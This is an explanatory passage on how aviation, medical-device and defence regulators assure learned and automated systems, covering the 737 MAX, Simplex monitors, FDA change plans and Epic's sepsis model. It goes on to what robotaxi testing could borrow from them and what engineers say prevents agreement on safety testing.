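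In June 2026, EASA (2026) published for comment its draft guidance on "advanced automation", which includes operations where the human is remote or absent. These operations are the closest aviation equivalent to a robotaxi.

Software that keeps learning in service is further off. The FAA's roadmap separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed, from "learning" systems, which adapt. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the FAA warns that adapting could make a system less safe than it originally was, and that regulators might have to certify it repeatedly.

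### The Boeing 737 MAX

A strict process can also miss a fatal flaw in ordinary software. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 21 degrees too high. In response, the plane's MCAS software pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the crew kept raising it again until they lost control. A second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed less than five months later after another false reading. The two accidents killed 346 people.

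MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, did what its requirements specified. The mistake was in the hazard analysis, where Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and follow an existing procedure. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested this assumption with all the alarms that a failed sensor would set off at once.

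Late in development, after flight tests, Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface at a time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, without fully reassessing what a false activation would do. Some of the people who checked Boeing's work for the FAA were Boeing employees, under a long-standing system of delegation.

The accidents came from a wrong assumption about people and a change that nobody fully reassessed, so better code coverage would not have helped. Developers of learned systems face both problems, as well as those that come from learning.

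Aviation's regime can still serve as a model. Authorities grounded the whole 737 MAX fleet, independent investigators published the causes of the crashes, and the US ban lasted 20 months. The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and activates only once for each event.

### A simple monitor over a complex controller

If engineers can't verify a learned controller, they can put a simpler program in charge of it. They call this run-time assurance. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an influential version, the Simplex architecture, around 2000. It works like this:

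1. A complex controller, perhaps a neural network, flies the aircraft most of the time.
2. A small monitor repeatedly checks whether the aircraft is about to leave the region from which it can still recover.
3. If it is, a switch hands control to a simple backup that engineers have verified by conventional means.
4. The backup brings the aircraft to a safe state, after which the complex controller may take over again.

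A delivery drone, for example, must not cross the boundary of an airport. It flies towards the boundary at 20 metres per second, and its backup can brake at 4 metres per second squared. Stopping takes *v*²/2*a*, or 50 metres. If checking and switching to the backup take half a second, the drone covers another 10 metres, so the monitor must act when the boundary is 60 metres away. Engineers can verify this rule without knowing anything about the network.

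The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind, with the human pilot as the complex controller. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the pilot has not acted by the last possible moment, perhaps because they have blacked out, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The US Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

The weak point is that the monitor must detect danger. If the drone's satellite receiver places it 15 metres farther from the boundary than it is, the monitor will act with only 45 metres left. The drone will then cross the boundary at about 11 metres per second, even though the monitor, switch and backup all work correctly.

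Boundaries and mountains are fixed and can be mapped in advance, but a car's monitor has to detect people, which is the task engineers could not verify in the first place. If the monitor uses the same network as the planner to detect pedestrians, it will miss the same ones. A separate radar check would help, although it might make the car brake for a metal sign. The monitor also can't rely on the network to flag unfamiliar inputs, because typical networks don't reliably recognise them.

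The backup also needs a safe state to move the system into. A drone can hover, but an airliner has to keep flying, and a car that stops in a freeway lane may be hit. Cruise's car was carrying out a backup manoeuvre when it pulled over with a woman underneath it.

Airliners have usually relied on a human as the backup. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a study for NASA, that current safety assurance depends on a pilot taking over from an automated function. Even trained pilots sometimes fail to do this safely. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft, which hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people aboard.

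### How the FDA approves software that changes

By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans. The FDA authorised most of these devices after the company showed that its product was "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This route seldom requires a trial of whether patients do better. A company can often test the software on stored scans and compare its answers with those of specialists.

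In medicine, software normally affects a patient only through a clinician. The National Academies observe that in most safety-critical engineering, by contrast, developers must show before release that a system is safe without human intervention.

The FDA can approve some updates to a medical device in advance. Normally a company must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law lets the company instead submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its first application. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

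Suppose a program flags possible strokes on brain scans, and its maker wants to retrain it for new brands of scanner. Under a hypothetical plan, each new version must find at least 90 percent of the strokes in 2,000 stored scans, and at least 87 percent of those in scans from each brand. Only versions that meet both requirements can go to hospitals. A change outside the plan, such as detecting tumours, needs a new application.

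Repeated testing can undermine such a plan. Suppose a version that is slightly too weak has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the company tries 20 such versions on different scans, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent

Reusing the same scans is also risky because developers may gradually tune the program to them. The plan therefore has to limit the number of attempts or require new scans, and someone outside the company should check that it does.

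### A sepsis model in a new hospital

Hospitals can also adopt prediction software that the FDA has never reviewed. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, offered its customers a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used the model before outside researchers published a large test of it.

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. They published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. Epic had reported accuracy scores between 0.76 and 0.83, but the model scored 0.63 in Michigan. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that the model ranks every patient with sepsis above every patient without it.

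At the alert level the researchers examined, the model flagged 18 percent of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67 percent. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The model found just 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time.

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital would before using it. In 2022 Epic released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first. That supported the main criticism, that a score from one set of hospitals did not carry over to another.

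In a later Michigan study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2024, Fahad Kamran, Jenna Wiens and colleagues found that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87 percent of the time when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62 percent when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 percent when they used only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model was probably relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they had ordered, so its overall score partly reflected the doctors' judgement.

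The FDA said in 2022 guidance that software that predicts sepsis counts as a medical device, and in 2024 it authorised one such tool, made by Prenosis.

Monitoring after approval remains weak. Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that companies had recalled 60 of the 950 authorised AI devices they examined. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without reported clinical testing were recalled more often. These figures include only problems that someone noticed. Manufacturers and hospitals have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but when a program gradually finds fewer tumours, there is no obvious event to report. In September 2025, the FDA was still asking the public how companies should measure the performance of AI devices in use.

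### Defence and the meaning of a demonstration

In 2015, a US Defense Department working group listed four challenges in testing autonomous systems, most of which also arise with robotaxis. There are too many possible situations to test, the surroundings are unpredictable, and interacting parts can behave in ways nobody designed. The fourth challenge is communication between people and machines, since an operator who misunderstands what a system is doing can't supervise it.

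In war, a system also faces an opponent who looks for its weaknesses. If a drone misidentifies vehicles under one kind of netting, and such netting covers 1 percent of the vehicles in a test, the weakness will hardly affect the drone's average score. An enemy who discovers it can put that netting on every vehicle. A failure rate measured in peacetime may then be worthless, which makes the statistical methods used for cars even less suitable.

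The department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons therefore requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt. Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before use, and the military must retest a system after changes to check that its safety features still work. But the department's capacity for this testing may be shrinking. In May 2025, the Defense Secretary ordered the office that oversees operational testing to cut its staff by about half.

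Human operators don't guarantee safety in defence either. In March 2003, a US Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, later found that the Patriot system operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust it.

Defence agencies also use a scale of technology readiness levels, developed by NASA, that runs from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in real missions. A prototype reaches level 6 when it has worked in a "relevant" environment, which reproduces the important conditions, and level 7 when it has worked in the operational environment itself. Cummings uses the scale to distinguish a demonstration in a relevant setting from one in a realistic setting, because companies can easily present the first as the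 second.

A robotaxi that avoids dummies on a closed track has reached level 6 at most. One that drives among ordinary traffic in Phoenix has reached a higher level, but only for Phoenix. The same car might still be at level 6 in a snowy city, and a major software update could return it to level 6 everywhere. The scale can expose an inflated claim, but it doesn't include a failure rate, so a prototype can reach level 7 after a few good runs.

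### What would transfer to roads

The sectors differ in when the regulator gets involved. The National Academies note that the FAA usually takes part early in development, while NHTSA comes in near the end.

| | Civil aviation | US medical devices | US defence | US robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The aviation authority, partly through delegated company staff | The FDA, after which each hospital decides whether to use the device | Senior officials and the military service | The manufacturer, with permits in some states |
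| Main evidence | Hazard analysis, a controlled development process, tests | Comparison with an existing device, often on stored data | Trials, including operational tests | The company's own tests and safety case |
| After an update | The company analyses the change and repeats the affected checks | A new application or an approved change plan | Repeat tests of safety features | No federal approval |
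| How failures are reported | Compulsory reports, independent investigations, confidential reports by crews | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | Internal investigations, some of them secret | Crash reports above a threshold |

The FDA's change plans look like the easiest practice to borrow. A robotaxi company could agree in advance with its regulator which updates it may release without further approval and which tests each one must pass. If the required tests in August 2025 had included stopped school buses, the company would have had to repeat those tests before releasing a change to its prediction software. The plan would fail if a change affected something the listed tests didn't cover, so it would also need some tests chosen by the regulator.

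Epic's sepsis model is a good argument for local testing. A company entering a new city could run its software in the background while a human drives, and publish the results before carrying passengers without a driver. Waymo's similar injury rates in five areas suggest that its cars' performance holds up better in new places than that of Epic's model, at least where winters are mild.

Aviation's practice of starting with low-risk functions, such as an altitude tool that can be wrong without hurting anyone, is harder to copy with a robotaxi, which has to detect pedestrians on its first trip. The nearest equivalent is to start at low speeds on simple roads, which reduces the harm from an error, although the car still has to detect pedestrians.

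The human safeguards transfer least well to cars. An airline pilot has had years of training and regular checks, and at cruising altitude usually has minutes to respond. In a car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour, there may be less than three seconds to respond. Controllers keep airliners apart, and most aircraft near them broadcast their positions, but a car has no such help in avoiding a child on a kerb. A radiologist can look at a scan again, but a remote worker can't review a braking decision in time to change it.

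Human oversight can fail even when people have time to think, as the Waymo worker who answered "No" about a school bus did. EASA (2026) warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The person needs training, clear alerts and a workable way to take over. False alarms are another problem. In Michigan, clinicians would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and someone who receives that many false alarms may start ignoring the true ones.

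Aviation's practice of reporting near misses could transfer more easily to roads. US pilots can file confidential reports of their own mistakes with NASA, so investigators learn about dangers from flights that ended safely. The National Academies propose that companies report crashes and near misses caused by a learned system misreading its surroundings, and that an independent body analyse the reports. A robotaxi has no driver to file a report, so the company would have to search the car's recordings for near misses, preferably using different software from the kind that drove the car.

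## What engineers and assessors say prevents agreement

Road regulators could borrow practices from aviation and medicine, but the engineers who build and test the cars would still have to agree on what counts as a pass. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed these engineers since at least 2017, and the answers suggest several obstacles to agreement.

### What the testers described

*Paving the roadway for safety of automated vehicles* (2017) drew on interviews and focus groups with 26 people from five countries who had a background in automotive safety testing, and concluded that test protocols for automated vehicles did not yet exist. *Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles* (Beringhoff, Greenyer and colleagues, 2022) lists problems gathered from interviews with experts in industry and research. It notes that the industry did agree that automated vehicles challenge its usual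 ways of testing.

For *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), Lou, Deng and colleagues interviewed developers from ten companies, then sent a questionnaire to 1,978 developers and received 100 complete replies. Of the respondents, 87 percent tested in simulation and 57 percent in the real world. Only 8 percent had done more than 100,000 kilometres of road testing. That distance is less than a four-thousandth of what Kalra and Paddock calculated was needed to show that a death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

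When Lou and colleagues asked what developers needed, 68 percent rated better tools for labelling data as important or very important, and 63 percent gave the same rating to ways to find unexpected situations. One interviewee's team discovered on California highways that its software had trouble distinguishing lane lines at sunset, a problem the team had no reason to expect from its scenario tests.

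The term "critical scenario" has no fixed meaning. Song, Engström and Runeson interviewed 13 people from seven companies in Sweden for *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023). Ten defined a critical scenario as one that could cause harm. Others meant any situation in which a sensor fails, or one that rarely happens. Two considered every relevant scenario critical while the technology is immature.

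In two interviews, engineers at the same company disagreed about whether testing the worst case is enough. One described testing the worst case for a sensor's range and assuming that easier cases would be safe. Two colleagues said that they could not rely on extreme cases in this way, especially for learned perception. The reversals that Li et al. found in simulation support the second view.

The latest studies show how the problem has moved. All ten of the developers whom Lou and colleagues interviewed worked on modular systems, and some considered end-to-end networks unable to handle complicated driving. Five years later, end-to-end networks were the main concern in Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), *From Research to Practice*, a study with 21 practitioners at one unnamed carmaker. Four practitioners proposed 12 open questions, and five rated them from 1 to 5. These are some of the results:

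| Question | Average rating |
|---|---|
| How does the design, end-to-end or modular, affect testing? | 4.4 |
| How can a company argue that its testing of an end-to-end system is complete? | 4.4 |
| How can it show that a simulation is credible? | 4.2 |
| How can it reuse safety evidence after software updates? | 3.8 |
| How can it argue that testing is complete for automated driving in general? | 3.4 |
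| How can it cover enough scenarios, including rare ones? | 2.8 |

With only five raters, the gap between 4.4 and 4.2 could come from one person choosing one point higher, but the gap between 4.4 and 2.8 is harder to explain that way.

The team then searched for research on the top two questions. They screened 1,389 papers and kept 17 that dealt explicitly with end-to-end driving. Sixteen of these describe ways to generate dangerous scenarios, and only one addresses whether testing is complete. This carmaker therefore has little research to help it decide when it has tested enough.

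### How far to trust the answers

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent study, draws on interviews of about an hour with nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries. The researchers recruited seven of the nine through people they already knew. If one company in ten used some unusual method, a random sample of nine companies would have a 39 percent chance of missing it, and this sample was not random. None of the interviewees was in the United States, where Waymo, Tesla and Zoox are based.

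In the larger survey, by Lou and colleagues, only about one in 20 of the developers contacted replied in full, and those who did may differ from those who did not. More than half of the respondents worked in research institutes, while 7 percent worked for traditional carmakers.

The studies also overlap. Qunying Song led three of them, and *An Empirically Grounded Path Forward for Scenario-based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) reanalyses what the same 13 people in Sweden said. Counting papers would therefore overestimate how many people researchers have asked.

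Interviewees also have reason to protect their employers. Song, Gao and colleagues kept them anonymous, which probably made them more candid, but let them revise their transcripts and did not inspect any company's test records. Admitting that a manager released software after a failed test would be much riskier than complaining about missing standards, which doesn't harm the company, so interviews probably understate commercial pressure.

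### No shared meaning of "safe enough"

A group of 38 researchers and engineers who met for a week in April 2024 concluded that there was no broadly accepted numerical measure of safety for driving systems that use machine learning, and no standard set of test scenarios. They met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science seminars, and came from universities and organisations including Waymo, NVIDIA, Bosch, NASA and the NTSB. UL 4600's lead author, Philip Koopman, was one of the organisers. The seminar's report, *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), does not attribute views to individuals.

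Song, Gao and colleagues asked practitioners how their companies decide that they have tested enough. One interviewee compares results with requirements set before testing begins. Another described releasing software in stages, each with a mileage target. Two rely partly on experience when it is unclear where to stop, and two said time and resources influence how much they test. A car could satisfy one of these rules and fail another, so "finished testing" means different things at different companies.

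Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what practitioners and researchers need for testing both modular and end-to-end driving systems. From participants' responses and 105 papers, they also identified a lack of comprehensive testing criteria (*Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*).

Differing acceptance criteria are the best-supported explanation for the disagreement, because they are written into the laws. But agreeing on a number would not settle how to test. Leahy and colleagues, from the robotics verification committee of the engineering society IEEE, use the example of a limit of one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight. Ruling out a higher rate with 95 percent confidence would take about 3 million hours without an accident, or almost seven years for 100 cars that each drive 12 hours of daylight a day. They point out that a company gathering this evidence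 on the road would have an unverified system in service throughout.

The alternative is to work out what each part of the car must do for the whole car to meet the limit. Even a simple rule, such as stopping at least ten feet from a pedestrian, involves recognising the person, deciding to stop and applying the brakes. Engineers describe these tasks in different terms, and Leahy and colleagues consider it difficult to combine proofs about each task into a proof about the whole car. Two companies with the same accident limit could therefore set different requirements for their cameras.

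### Secret data and different designs

Participants at Dagstuhl said companies in the industry tend to treat training data as a competitive edge, which makes their models harder for others to evaluate. The managing director of a small Japanese company told Song, Gao and colleagues that developers rarely share comparable results, sensor configurations or evaluation procedures. Tesla and Zoox, for example, do not publish their robotaxis' mileage.

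Some test data is public despite this secrecy. In the survey by Lou and colleagues, 54 percent of respondents took test scenarios from public benchmarks, including one that Waymo publishes. An engineer in Sweden wanted to go further by building a shared pool of data, and thought universities could help because they do not compete with carmakers.

Sharing recordings would help less than it seems, because a recording depends on the sensors that made it. Interviewees in Sweden said that a company might have to collect its data again after changing its own sensor setup. A recording from a rival with cameras in other positions, or without lidar, would be even harder to use. One interviewee suggested recording traffic with roadside sensors instead. These could show, for example, how a cyclist moved through a junction, and each company could then simulate what its own sensors would have detected.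 This would work only if the simulated sensors were realistic.

Differences in design also limit which tests companies can share. The University of Michigan's simulations gave Autoware's planning software the true position of every object. A tester can't do this with a single network that turns camera images directly into steering, because it has no separate planning stage to receive the positions. The tester would have to generate realistic images instead, which is much harder.

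Cars with different designs can still be given the same test as whole vehicles. AAA drove cars from four manufacturers at the same dummy without needing to know how their software worked. Differences in design therefore explain why there is no common test for components, and part of why simulation is difficult, but not why there is no common track test.

### Two ideas of evidence

According to Troubitsyna and colleagues, the safety and machine-learning communities have come to approach the problem differently. Machine-learning engineers usually measure how well a model performs on data. The Dagstuhl group objected that a "safety metric" for a model is a contradiction, because safety is a property of the whole system and the same model can be harmless in one car and deadly in another.

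Machine-learning engineers and safety engineers can disagree about the same test result. In a hypothetical example, two networks each miss a pedestrian in one image out of 1,000, so both score 99.9 percent, and the car takes ten images a second. If the first network's misses are independent, it will practically never miss the same person for a full second. If the second network misses people in dark green coats against a hedge, it may miss one of them in all ten images. A machine-learning engineer might try to raise the score, while a safety engineer would want to know which people the network misses.

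This concern is realistic. The carmaker's practitioners told Song, Nouri and colleagues that they had seen problems where the colour of a pedestrian's clothing could make perception software miss part or all of the person. AAA's night tests with high-visibility clothing suggested something similar.

The Dagstuhl group traced the disagreement to the lack of a theory of how learned models fail. Engineers know how metal parts wear out and how logical errors arise in conventional code, so they know what to control and test. Nobody understands the failures of learned models as well, so a safety engineer can't say which tests would be enough, and a machine-learning engineer has no strong reason to accept the safety engineer's list of tests.

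Some evidence suggests that the divide is narrower in daily work. Two developers interviewed by Lou and colleagues measure the accuracy of lane detection and also check whether it stays consistent from one video frame to the next. The consistency check would help reveal a lane line that the system detects only intermittently, though it could miss a pedestrian whom the system never detects.

### Regulators' expertise and the pressure to launch

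Another proposed explanation is that regulators lack the expertise to choose a method. Switzerland raised a related question at the UN when it asked about the competence of approval authorities. But the people interviewed in the studies were developers and researchers, and nobody on the Dagstuhl participant list came from an authority that approves vehicles. These sources therefore can't show how much regulators know.

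A regulator can also seem to lack expertise when what it lacks is data. The Dagstuhl group considered it essential for regulators and crash investigators to have access to recorded data, including data from events that did not end in a crash. For example, a car might briefly classify a child as a traffic cone and then correct itself. Even an excellent engineer at NHTSA could not find that error in a company's summary of its collisions.

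Cummings and others blame commercial motives. The Dagstuhl group reported conflicts on standards committees between engineers and "corporate voices", and listed business-motivated decisions among the threats to acceptable safety. Two practitioners interviewed by Song, Gao and colleagues said limits on time, equipment and schedules can reduce test coverage or force a team to accept known weaknesses. This is first-hand evidence of pressure, but every industry has deadlines, and neither account shows that a company released a car it believed to be unsafe.

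Seminar participants also disagreed over how companies should remove the human safety driver. They had seen companies drive a certain distance without a crash, remove the driver, and use the growing mileage to support further driving. Some argued that a company could not sell a driverless car without showing it worked with nobody at the wheel. Others thought companies removed the driver for marketing, and that a safety driver should stay while the company was still building confidence.

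Engineers and assessors also identified a statistical problem with judging a system by its crash record. One crash can change the result substantially, which gives the company a reason to argue that the crash was a freak event, that another driver caused it, or that the next software version has fixed the fault. Any of these may be true, but if the company decides after each crash whether to count it, the record will tend to make the system look safer than it is.

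Commercial pressure more easily explains why a company might stop testing early than why the industry lacks a common method. A common test could even help a company launch sooner by giving it a clear target. But companies whose cars would do badly on the test would have the most to lose, so they have a reason to prefer their own method.

### The case that methods are converging

One could argue that "no consensus" is out of date, because testing and regulation have changed. In 2017, researchers reported that there were no test protocols for automated vehicles. By 2026, interviewees described certification tests with predefined scenarios, and governments had adopted the UN rules on the evidence companies must submit.

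Daily practice has also become similar. Eight of the nine practitioners in *In the Driver's Seat* described the same general progression, in which engineers test models and software in simulation, then add the real computer, and then the real vehicle. They generally organise these tests around scenarios. The interviewees worked in countries including Sweden, China and Japan, so the similarity is unlikely to come from one national regulator or one company's habits.

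Several of them expected the remaining differences to shrink. Two predicted that companies would become more open as more cars reached the road, and another expected systematic scenario tests to reduce the industry's reliance on past mileage. Leahy and colleagues were also optimistic that engineers would solve verification problems, but declined to predict when.

This convergence is mostly in the kinds of test and the form of the evidence. Leahy and colleagues describe a shift from following a general standard to assembling an argument for one system, so two companies can submit safety cases that have little in common. Participants at Dagstuhl disagreed about what a safety case is for. Some researchers treat it as a model that a computer can use to calculate confidence, while others see it mainly as a way for people to explain their reasoning.

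Governments have also found gaps in the UN rules. Practitioners in the 2026 interviews described very similar test programmes, but they reported no generally effective way to set an overall acceptance criterion or to build a safety argument for a learned system.

None of these studies had several assessors judge the same safety case independently and then compared their verdicts, which would be a more direct way to measure agreement. If the assessors disagreed, their written reasons would show whether they had set different limits, distrusted different evidence, or noticed different gaps.
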